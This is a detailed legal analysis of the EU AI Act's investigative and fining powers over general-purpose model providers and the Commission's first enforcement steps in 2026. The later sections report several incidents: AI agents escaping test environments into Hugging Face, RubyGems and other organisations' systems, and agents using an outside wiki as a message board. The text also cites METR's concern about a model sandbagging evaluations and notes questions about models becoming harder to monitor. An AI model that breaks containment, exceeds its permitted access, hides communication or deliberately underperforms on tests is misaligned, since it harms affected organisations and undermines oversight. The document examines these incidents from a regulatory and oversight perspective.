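Companies that have signed the Code of Practice send the AI Office a report on each new model. These reports may be wrong, and companies that haven't signed don't have to send them. To check either kind of company, the European Commission relies on Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the AI Act. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes these as investigative and punitive tools, scattered across the Act, that all took effect on 2 August 2026. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 sets out the procedure for using them.

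### Requests, evaluations and orders

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for the documentation it must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and for any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for a wrong answer.

Article 92 allows the AI Office to test the model after consulting the AI Board. The Office may test to assess compliance when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests, and can request access through an application programming interface (API, the connection through which software uses a model) or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

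Under Article 93, the Commission can request three kinds of measures "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level;
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it from the market or recalling it.

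Oddly, Article 93 requires the Commission to evaluate a model before demanding better safeguards, but not before taking the model off the market. The general principle of proportionality still applies, so the Commission could not simply go straight to a recall. A recall would also achieve little once thousands of people have downloaded the model.

The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before using any of these powers. If, during the dialogue about measures, the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce a risk, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action.

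### How large a fine can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* lists four grounds for a fine: infringing the Act, failing to answer a request for information or answering it misleadingly, failing to carry out a measure under Article 93, and failing to give access for an evaluation. A provider can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

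The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €50 billion is €1.5 billion, which is 3% of its turnover. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is only €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million.

The fixed amount could therefore exceed a start-up's annual income. For infringements involving AI systems, Article 99 caps fines for smaller companies at the lower of the two limits, but Article 101 has no equivalent rule for providers of models. A small provider has to rely on the requirement that fines be proportionate. The Commission must also consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the provider has made under a code of practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

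### Access to the model

Before the Commission can test a model under the new regulation, it must adopt a decision that specifies what access it wants, by what technical means and by when. It can also set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, so a provider could not comply by offering a connection too slow for a large test.

The access can include the source code, the model's weights (its learned parameters), the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while testers interact with the model. It can also include every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The list is open-ended, but the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation".

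Access was the most disputed part of the Commission's draft of March 2026. The software trade association BSA (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the Commission to remove source code, weights and employee-level access from the draft. BSA argued that weights are a prime target for hostile states, and that anyone who has them can retrain the model for other purposes. In its view, officials could learn what they needed through a controlled API or a secure testing environment in the developer's custody.

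In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, a submission for the Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) defended the wide list. He cited METR, which tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2025 and reported that its test set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". Testers who see only a model's answers may not be able to tell whether it is deliberately doing worse.

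Uuk has the better argument for the hardest cases, such as suspected loss of control, but many questions about compliance don't require the weights. The regulation leaves whether to require them to each access decision, which a provider can challenge in court. BSA could not have won its argument about source code, because Article 92 mentions source code and an implementing act cannot remove it from the Act.

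BSA was more persuasive on hosting. Many providers rent computers from cloud companies or distribute models through other firms' platforms, and may have no legal right to give officials access to them. BSA wanted to limit the duty to infrastructure that the provider owns or controls, but the Commission did not add that limit.

#### Switching off the logs

The Commission can require a provider to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that could read the test questions in its logs might adjust the model to pass the test.

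CCIA Europe (2026), the European branch of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, objected that companies also use logs to detect intruders. Article 55 requires providers to secure their models, and a company with its logs off might not notice a theft during the evaluation. Both concerns are legitimate, and the words "to the extent necessary" let the Commission address them. It could, for example, have the provider stop recording the content of the evaluation prompts but keep recording who connects to the servers and how much data leaves them. Asking for access to the weights and the removal of every log at the same time would be reckless.

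### Choosing the experts

The Commission normally selects outside evaluators through a call for expressions of interest. It can use the call to build a standing list and pick experts from it without a new selection. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or hire experts under the EU's ordinary rules on public contracts.

To assess an expert's independence, the Commission weighs contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months, earlier appointments as an evaluator for the Commission, and shared ownership, management, staff or resources. A recent contract with a provider therefore doesn't automatically exclude an expert. Each expert must submit a declaration of interests and remain independent throughout the appointment. The Commission must also assess the expert's information security.

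A provider can submit reasoned observations if it thinks an expert fails the criteria. The Commission may then end the appointment, but only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails them. (The regulation cites the wrong paragraph here, but this should not affect the provider's right to submit observations.) The Commission may also dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential information or whose independence is in serious doubt.

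Uuk wanted looser rules at first and stricter ones in the long run. Until August 2028, he would have let people move straight from AI companies into evaluation, because qualified candidates are so scarce. After that, he would have excluded experts who had a conflict of interest in the previous 12 months. He also wanted to bar evaluators from joining a provider for 12 months afterwards, so that nobody would write a favourable report in the hope of a job. The Commission did not adopt that bar, which would probably have been the most useful of his proposals, given how much AI companies pay.

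CCIA Europe opposed appointing evaluators from the scientific panel, partly because the panel also issues alerts. Article 92 of the Act expressly allows such appointments, so the objection fails legally. It still has some practical force, because the regulation does not prevent a panel member who voted for an alert about a model from then evaluating that model. The Commission can avoid this by appointing someone else.

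### Opening and closing a case

The Commission opens formal proceedings when it is considering a fine. It can request information, evaluate a model or request measures without opening them, so an investigation can be well advanced before a case formally exists.

Article 5(3) of the regulation also allows the Commission to order interim measures before it opens proceedings. To do so, it must find at first sight that the provider has infringed the Act, and that the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects. The measures can include keeping the model off the market.

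If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the case with a formal decision. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider under Article 89 of the Act. If such a complaint started the case, the complainant can give its views before the Commission closes it. Uuk warned that these companies depend on the provider for access and prices, and may stay silent for fear of retaliation. He asked the Commission to treat a complainant's identity as confidential by default. The final text protects "other confidential information" but does not mention complainants' identities.

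The Commission can reopen a closed case if the provider breaks its commitments, if the measures prove ineffective, if the decision was based on incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. This list is not exhaustive, so a provider can never be entirely sure that a case is over.

### Defending against a fine

Before it fines a provider, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, and can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline. The reply may not exceed 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, not counting annexes that contain only evidence.

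The regulation doesn't provide for an oral hearing. BSA asked for one, with an independent hearing officer, as in EU competition cases. A hearing might well help in a dispute about whether a test was good enough, because experts could question each other in person. The Court of Justice can review the fine in full, but only after the Commission has imposed it.

After it receives the preliminary findings, the provider can ask to see the file. The regulation separates what the company itself sees from what its advisers see:

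| Who | What they can see |
|---|---|
| The provider | Every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets and other confidential information removed |
| Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts | In principle, every document on the file without redactions, under confidentiality terms set by the Commission |
| Neither | Confidential and internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board, the scientific panel and national authorities |

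The advisers may not be employees of the provider or pass on what they read. If one of them takes a job with the provider or a competitor during the investigation or within three years after it, both the adviser and the provider must inform the Commission. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from the advisers.

This arrangement comes from competition law and makes sense if the file contains a rival's test results or a customer's complaint. But the model's own engineers, who know it best, may not be able to see the evidence against it. The outside advisers have one week after receiving access to request a version of a document that they can show the company.

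CCIA Europe mainly worried that one company's secrets would end up in another company's case. If the Commission rejects a claim that a document is confidential, the document's owner has only one week to object. CCIA Europe wanted extensions for large or complicated sets of documents, but the final text keeps the one-week period.

### The five-year limit

The Commission has five years from the day of an infringement to impose a fine. If the infringement continues, the five years begin when it ends. Any action the Commission takes for its investigation restarts the period, including a request for information or access, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of proceedings. However often the period restarts, the Commission must impose the fine within ten years, not counting time during which its decision is before the Court of Justice.

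Suppose a provider gives the Commission a misleading answer on 10 March 2027. The dates below ignore the rule that periods start on the next working day.

| Date | Event | Last date for a fine |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2027 | The provider gives the misleading answer | 10 March 2032 |
| 15 September 2030 | The Commission requests more information about it | 15 September 2035 |
| 2 June 2034 | The Commission requests access to the model | 10 March 2037, because of the ten-year cap |
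| 1 February 2036 | The Commission fines the provider, which goes to court | The period stops running |
| 1 April 2038 | The Court annuls the fine on procedural grounds | 10 May 2039 |

Without the cap, the request of June 2034 would have given the Commission until June 2039. The case then spends 26 months in court, and the Commission can add this time to the ten-year cap. It has until May 2039 to correct the error and adopt a new decision, more than twelve years after the misleading answer. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it, and this period can also restart.

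CCIA Europe wanted each action to pause the period rather than restart it, which would have left the Commission much less time in the example. The Commission kept the restart, which Uuk had supported because complex investigations take years. But ten years is a long time for an AI model. By 2037 the provider would probably have retired the model, and the engineers who built it may have left.

### What changed after the consultation

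The account of the draft by PPC Land (2026) and the submissions show what the Commission changed before it adopted the regulation in July:

| Subject | Draft | Final text | Who asked for what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of access | Open list, not tied to the purpose of the evaluation | Open list, but access must suit the objectives | BSA and CCIA Europe wanted a narrower power |
| Logging | "Disable and remove" | "Disable" | BSA and CCIA Europe wanted the rule deleted; Uuk supported it |
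| Experts' declarations of interests | Not required | Required | Uuk wanted them, and wanted them published |
| Objecting to an expert | No formal way | Reasoned observations | CCIA Europe wanted a right to object |
| Minimum time to reply to findings | 14 days | 21 days | CCIA Europe wanted four weeks, or two months in complex cases |
| Page limit | 50 | 50 | CCIA Europe wanted exceptions |
| Reopening a case | "At any time" | Those words removed, more examples of grounds | CCIA Europe wanted it only for significant new evidence |
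| Live data from a provider | The Commission sets the method | It may first invite the provider to propose another | CCIA Europe wanted consultation |
| Interim measures | Before proceedings open | Unchanged | CCIA Europe wanted them deleted; Uuk wanted them available throughout |
| Publishing evaluation results | No provision | No provision | Uuk wanted redacted summaries |

The Commission made concessions mostly on safeguards and kept its powers, including the most intrusive kinds of access. Industry got an extra week to reply and a way to object to experts. The Netherlands-based association AI & Partners may have influenced the new limit on access. According to PPC Land, the association proposed the phrase "access necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives" on the day the draft appeared. The adopted text uses the weaker word "appropriate" instead of "necessary".

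The public got the least from the regulation, because the Commission can evaluate a model, find serious problems and settle the matter through commitments without publishing the test results. Uuk proposed publishing summaries with trade secrets removed, which would have taken the Commission little effort and let Parliament judge the quality of its evaluations.

### Did the Commission have the power to create interim measures?

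The regulation is an implementing act, so it may not add to the AI Act. The Commission based it on Article 92(6) of the Act, which covers arrangements for evaluations, and Article 101(6), which covers "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may lead to a fine. Neither mentions interim measures. CCIA Europe argued that Article 5(3) of the regulation therefore exceeds the Act, and that EU law gives the Commission such powers only over AI systems.

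The wording supports CCIA Europe. An order to keep a model off the market is hardly a safeguard for its provider. It also isn't obviously an arrangement for proceedings, because Article 5(3) applies only before proceedings open. Parliament and the Council evidently knew how to grant such a power in legislation. In 2022, two years before they adopted the AI Act, they gave the Commission interim powers over digital companies in Article 70 of the Digital Services Act and Article 24 of the Digital Markets Act.

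If Article 5(3) created a separate power, the Commission might also be unable to fine a company merely for disobeying an order made under it. Article 101 provides for fines when a provider ignores a measure requested "under Article 93", but it doesn't mention orders under an implementing regulation.

The Commission's best argument is that this power is part of the one it already has under Article 93, which allows it to request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model without first opening proceedings or proving an infringement. If the Commission can take a model off the market indefinitely, it can presumably do so for a few weeks while it investigates. On this reading, Article 5(3) only describes how the Commission will use an existing power in an emergency, and even adds the condition that the Commission must find an apparent infringement.

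The Court of Justice accepted similar reasoning in *Camera Care v Commission* (792/79 R, 1980). The competition regulation of the time allowed the Commission to order companies to end infringements but did not mention interim measures. The Court held that the Commission could still order them, because otherwise its final decision might come too late to have any effect. Uuk similarly argues on policy grounds that interim measures are indispensable to credible product safety law, because a failure in one model can spread quickly to every product built on it.

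*Camera Care* also required interim measures to be urgent and temporary, and it required the Commission to respect the companies' right to be heard. Article 5(3) requires urgency but sets no maximum duration. Article 94 of the Act already gives model providers the procedural rights in the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, including a right to be heard, although CCIA Europe also complained that Article 5(3) contains none. A company normally has at least ten working days to comment before a measure is taken. If the matter is too urgent for that, the company can comment as soon as possible afterwards. Much of Article 5(3)'s wording on urgency closely follows this exception.

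The power is probably lawful if the Commission treats it as an urgent use of Article 93, but probably not if the Commission treats it as a new power. A careful Commission would cite Article 93 in any interim order, limit the order to a few weeks and hear the provider promptly. It should avoid using Article 5(3) for measures that Article 93 doesn't cover, even though the word "including" seems to allow this. The member states' committee approved the regulation, but this cannot make up for a missing legal basis.

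The same limit explains why another of Uuk's requests failed. He pointed out that Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", daily charges that pressure a company until it complies, but sets no grounds, procedure or maximum for them. He asked the Commission to fill this gap in the regulation. The final text also mentions such payments without creating them. Creating a new penalty and setting its maximum would have been much harder to defend than interim measures.

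### Fines for conduct before August 2026

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 took effect a year before the power to fine in Article 101. Suppose a provider released a new model with systemic risk on 1 October 2025 without assessing its risks, and completed the assessment on 1 December 2026. It infringed the Act for 14 months, and Article 101 applied only during the last four.

The Commission can very probably fine the company for those four months. It is less clear whether it can also count the first ten months. The regulation's five-year period would reach back to October 2025, and the regulation contains no exception for earlier conduct. The Commission could argue that the duty already existed and that every provider had been able to read Article 101 since 2024. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, the Court allowed the Commission to apply a stricter method of calculating fines to older infringements,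 because companies could have foreseen the change.

But in that case the power to fine already existed when the companies broke the law. Article 49 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence, and Article 101 did not apply until August 2026. The Court has applied this ban on retroactive penalties to competition fines, so it would probably apply it here too. A limitation period also only restricts a power to fine and can't create one for an earlier date.

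The Commission probably can't fine conduct that ended before 2 August 2026, and when it sets fines for continuing infringements, it should probably count only the time since that date. It can still use evidence from before then. If it asks a company today what it tested in early 2026, a false answer is a new infringement with its own fine. Whether earlier conduct can be fined isn't an issue for older models that have until August 2027 to comply.

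### AI systems built on a provider's own model

If the same company makes a chatbot and the model inside it, the Commission now supervises both, but under different rules. The amended Article 75 gives the AI Office exclusive competence over such systems, including when another company in the same group makes the model. The new Articles 75a to 75d set out the Office's powers. The Office also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines.

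If OpenAI offers an assistant based on its own model, the AI Office supervises both. If an unrelated insurance company builds a claims assistant on OpenAI's model, a national authority supervises the assistant and the AI Office supervises only the model. National authorities also supervise some systems even when one company made both the model and the system, such as those in critical infrastructure, in the administration of justice, and in products covered by EU product law.

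The powers over systems are in several respects stronger:

| | General-purpose models | AI systems under Article 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Entering company premises | No express power | Yes, in the EU, if necessary with police help |
| Daily penalties | Mentioned, but with no grounds or maximum | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |
| Maximum fine for misleading information | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million |
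| Recovering the costs of an investigation | No provision | Yes, for cases of non-compliance |
| Publishing decisions | No duty to publish fines | Duty to publish decisions on infringements and commitments |

For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, 5% of average daily turnover is about €6.8 million a day. The fine for a banned use of AI can reach 7% of turnover or €35 million, which is higher than any fine for a model.

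The AI Office could therefore search a company's European offices to investigate its chatbot, but it has no express power to search them to investigate the model inside the chatbot. However, Article 75a lets the Office use the information it collects for the purposes of "this Regulation", meaning the whole AI Act, so evidence from a lawful search about the chatbot could seemingly support a case about the model, as long as the chatbot was not merely a pretext.

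Parliament and the Council wrote these powers into the Act. The Commission had originally proposed to enforce the rules under the Market Surveillance Regulation "as specified in an implementing act", according to a working paper published by the Council of the EU. The final approach gives the powers a firmer legal basis than interim measures against model providers have. It leaves the Commission to settle the practical details of access to the file and limitation periods.

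The Commission published a draft on those details in autumn 2026. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years, and that companies would see the full file only through outside advisers. Both rules closely resemble those for models.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (19 November 2026), Uuk and Eliška Andrš broadly support the draft's rules on limitation periods and access to the file. They ask for equal treatment of the parties on time limits and better protection for third parties who give the Commission information. This protection matters more for AI systems than for models, because only companies that build on a model have a formal right to complain about its provider,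 while anyone can complain about a system under Article 85, including people who have no lawyer and don't know who might read the file.

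## The first months of enforcement

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over model providers on 2 August 2026, just after two embarrassing disclosures. In July, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Anthropic disclosed by the end of the month that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Commission officials reacted mildly at first, saying on 31 July that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

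The AI Office had planned a gentle start too. WSGR Data Advisor, a blog of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, reports that the Office preferred to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", informal exchanges about how a provider meets its duties, and to turn to formal powers if these didn't resolve its concerns. They are less formal than the Act's "structured dialogue". Three weeks later, the Office used a formal power for the first time.

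### The requests of 24 August

On 24 August, providers received a document titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes that it was not that simple. Providers of models with systemic risk also got questions about Article 55.

The title probably comes from EU competition law, where a company can be fined for giving a misleading answer to a "simple request" but not for ignoring one. The AI Act doesn't make this distinction, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to answer any request under Article 91. In practice, the Commission seems to be following the competition model. It can send a second request to a company that doesn't answer, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which is based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen.

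Some of the requests were about safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The other requests, about copyright and transparency, went to developers that had not published the summary of their training data or had not answered the Commission's informal questions about copyright.

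The copyright strand was an easy place to start, because anyone can see whether a company has published a summary. The safety strand matters more for interpreting Article 55. The article never mentions outside evaluators, and whether it requires them was one of the main disputes over the Code of Practice. The Commission's questions about outside evaluators don't create a duty to use them, since it may ask for any information it needs to assess compliance. But a company that has not signed the Code and gives outsiders no access must now tell the Commission, which can fine it, and will presumably want to explain what it does instead.

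Press reports put the number of recipients at more than 30 but differ on what the Commission asked them. According to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*, a Reuters report from October, all of them received the safety questions first and the copyright questions later. Euractiv gives the figure of 30 only for the copyright questions. Euractiv's version is more plausible because Epoch AI's 2025 list of models above the compute threshold includes only 12 developers. The Reuters report also gives the maximum fine as 7% of turnover, but that limit applies to banned uses of AI, not to models.

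#### Who received one

The Commission has not named the companies. Virkkunen told Euractiv that they included some developers of the most advanced models, and she confirmed to Reuters in October that Chinese companies had received requests. She said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier described the two strands, and the requests went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

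It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic were on the August list. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, which suggests that both companies were included. But both were in close contact with the AI Office and voluntarily gave it documents before it sent them formal requests about the incidents, so they were probably among the providers the Commission left out in August.

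### Which incidents the companies reported

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The incidents of 2026 gave the first public evidence of how companies and the Commission interpret those words.

| Incident | When it became public | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and reached RubyGems, a public library of software packages | 11 September | None, as the Commission has acknowledged |
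| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | July | Yes, according to Euractiv |
| An Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations | By 31 July | Not publicly known |
| OpenAI's agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board | OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | Yes, but the Commission did not disclose the date |
| Google's Gemini accessed the systems of three companies during a test | 18 September | Not publicly known |

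The break-in at Hugging Face does not fit easily into the Act's definition of a serious incident. Nobody died, and a website for sharing models is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure. The break-in might count as serious harm to property, or as a breach of fundamental rights obligations if it exposed personal data. It fits much better under serious cybersecurity breaches, a category that the Commission added in its published answers and for which the Code sets a five-day reporting limit. OpenAI has signed the Code, and by reporting the break-in it avoided a dispute about whether that category has any basis in the Act. A company that has not signed the Code might be less willing to report a similar breach.

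The wiki case suggests an even broader reading. Leaving messages on somebody else's wiki probably does little damage, but OpenAI still reported it, as the Commission confirmed to Reuters on 7 September. One report isn't much evidence, since a company under this much scrutiny may report things it doesn't have to. But if other providers also report such cases, loss of control over a model may come to count as a serious incident even when it causes little harm.

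#### Delay

Regnier would not say when the report about the wiki arrived. Cornelißen cites a report in The Next Web that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. If they waited until then to report it and the five-day limit applied, they were late. Regnier did say that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and that companies have to be precise about the measures they intend to take.

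RubyGems is a better test of the duty because OpenAI filed nothing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has admitted the company failed to submit a required report. Outside researchers published the incident on 11 September, about four months after it happened. How serious the failure is depends on when OpenAI first suspected its own models, since that is when the Code's reporting period starts. If OpenAI knew in May, it left the incident unreported for almost six weeks after the Commission gained the power to impose fines. If it learned of the incident from the researchers, the reporting period only began in September.

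Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, according to 高. It is unclear from public reports whether OpenAI notified the AI Office before or after publishing the post. Even a prompt report would have gone to the AI Office, not to Benifei, and Article 55 doesn't require the Office to inform Parliament or the public. None of the five incidents became public through the AI Office.

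### Talk of recalls

On 11 September, a journalist at the Commission's daily briefing asked about OpenAI's agents. Regnier answered that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could evaluate models, demand that providers reduce risks and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen notes that this was the first time the Commission had publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

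The powers Regnier listed were already in Articles 92 and 93, so the statement had no legal effect. A recall also would not have prevented these incidents, because the models escaped from the companies' own tests, and a model that is not sold in Europe can still attack a European server. But the threat of losing the EU market gives a provider a financial reason to run its tests more carefully.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, considers market restrictions one of the strongest tools in the Act. But he told Soares that a provider can claim to have fixed the problem, or shut down one model and use another. He would rather the authorities clarified what safeguards they can require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its provider solves the safety problems. Such a safeguard would have been more useful than a market restriction in all five cases. However,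 the Commission can demand new safeguards only after its own evaluation of the model has raised serious concern, and it has not announced any evaluation. It would be quicker for a company to offer the safeguard as a commitment.

By 10 September, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. The companies probably gave it access voluntarily. The Commission must adopt a formal decision to compel access under Article 92, and in December its spokesperson still described its steps towards the two companies as requests for information only. ENISA's results could still help the AI Office decide whether a compulsory evaluation is worthwhile.

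### From October to December

By mid-October the Commission had moved from dialogue to formal requests with OpenAI and Anthropic as well. On 12 October, Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that the Commission was demanding answers from both companies about the risks of their models. Two days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation. According to Constantin's summary of the Euronews report, the AI Office had decided that the documents the companies supplied voluntarily were insufficient.

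The European Commission confirmed the requests in November. It had asked the two companies about every instance in which a model breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. Because the requests cover every instance, the Commission can fine a company for leaving out an incident that ended before August 2026, though it probably can't fine the company for the incident itself.

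The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to an article by Maximilian Henning summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Henning describes these questions as a request for additional information, so they may have been a second round. Google does not appear in any of these accounts, although it had disclosed in September that its model had entered three companies' systems.

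On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays the report and the Commission's more cautious reply, in which a spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced a compulsory evaluation, a structured dialogue, a formal proceeding or a fine against any provider of a general-purpose model.

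This pace is normal for EU digital law. The largest online platforms had to comply with the Digital Services Act from late August 2023. The Commission opened its first formal proceedings under that law, against X, in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. If a case against OpenAI took as long, the fine would come around the end of 2028, by which time the company would probably have retired the models involved.

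### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic can argue that all of this happened during tests. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing on the market. In his view, applying the AI Office's powers to unreleased models raises complex questions of interpretation.

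The Commission still maintains the position in its 2025 guidelines that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. Article 55 mentions development, which gives this reading some support.

The companies' obligations depend largely on which models they were testing. Stan reports that one of the two models in the Hugging Face break-in was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If OpenAI had already marketed Sol, or another version from the same pre-training run, in the EU, the exemption should not apply, because the guidelines treat all versions from the same run as one model. But if OpenAI first marketed a version from that run before August 2025, the same rule would give it until August 2027 to comply. Cornelißen cites a report by the German technology site heise that the Commission declined to comment on which model versions are available in the EU.

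If a company released the model only after the incident, the Commission could examine whether its pre-release risk assessment took the incident into account. The offence would then be the poor assessment rather than the escape. Bloomberg's sources similarly argued that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the company never released the model or a related version, the Commission has very little basis for acting.

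Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", but the argument that this covers an agent that escapes from a simulated network into another company's servers is weak. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI *system* for its intended purpose, to gather data, and the agent reached those servers by accident.

Gori also draws a comparison with EU product liability law, which lets manufacturers argue in their defence that they never meant to lose control of the product. He asks whether it should be enough for an AI company to say that it didn't want an incident, or whether regulators should assess what it did to prevent one. Under the AI Act, the Commission would have to assess this anyway before imposing a fine, because it must prove intent or negligence. A provider would find negligence hard to deny if one model had escaped and it ran the next test with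 the same safeguards.

The Commission therefore has a reasonable case if the models, or closely related ones, were on the EU market, and a poor one otherwise. An amendment to Article 2(8) could remove the doubt, for example by ending the exemption once a test affects outside systems. But the Commission has insisted that no new safeguards are needed. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for slower AI development, a spokesperson replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

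### Staff and money

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July. In September, the New York Times reported that the Office's AI safety unit, probably the same unit, had about 40 (cited in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The chairs of the Code wanted it to have 100. These staff have to check the answers from August and October, the incident reports, and the signatories' frameworks and reports on each new model.

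The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation, according to Mätzler, and the Commission has hired outside specialists such as METR. The Commission has a separate team for the Digital Services Act, under which it has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface recommends that this team and the AI Office connect their risk assessments, which would require few resources.

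Article 64(3), the sentence on adequate resources that Parliament and Council added through the Digital Omnibus, seems hard to enforce because it sets no staff number and leaves funding to the normal budget procedure. The EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, which member states are now discussing, will better indicate what they consider adequate.

#### Three channels for information

Outsiders have three ways to report problems to the AI Office. It opened the whistleblower tool in November 2025 and had added the other two by mid-August 2026. 高 describes who can use each:

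- Any person or organisation can use the complaint tool, based on Article 85, for suspected infringements within the AI Office's exclusive competence.
- Companies that build on a general-purpose model can complain that its provider has breached Articles 53 to 55, for example on documentation, copyright or cybersecurity.
- People who work with AI providers can use the whistleblower tool to report possible infringements confidentially.

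The whistleblower tool is the most useful of these for accidents during testing. Customers and the public can't see inside a company's test environment, and outside researchers took four months to publish what had happened at RubyGems. The tool was already open in May, so an employee who knew of the incident could have told the AI Office then. Whether employees use it depends on how far they trust the Commission to protect their identity.

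#### Too little, or too early to tell

Criticism has come even from the Commission president's own party. Axel Voss, a German member of Parliament and an ally of Ursula von der Leyen, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such fast changes. Benifei told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs, but that the Commission must give it the political backing, resources and expertise to act immediately.

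The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and two members of Parliament, wrote an open letter to the leaders of the member states in the European Council. According to Uuk, they urge the leaders to ensure full enforcement, so that the Commission's requests lead to evaluations and, if necessary, to fines and removal from the market. The signatories also object that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including compute figures and evaluation results.

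Virkkunen replied, in her interview with Reuters, that the legislators had anticipated new developments by requiring risk assessments, the involvement of outside experts and continued monitoring. She said that regulators were also giving companies guidance on how to evaluate their models and how much time to allow for it, and that the panel's 60 experts would make recommendations.

This is a good answer to companies that call the Act outdated, but not to Benifei, who agrees that the powers exist. Outside experts can help write good questions, as the panel did in October, but checking the answers is harder for them because the panel's rules let only a few members see confidential documents. Verification is the weakest point, as the open letter argues. If OpenAI's answer left out a containment breach, the AI Office would need either technical staff with access to the company's records or another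 group of outside researchers to notice.

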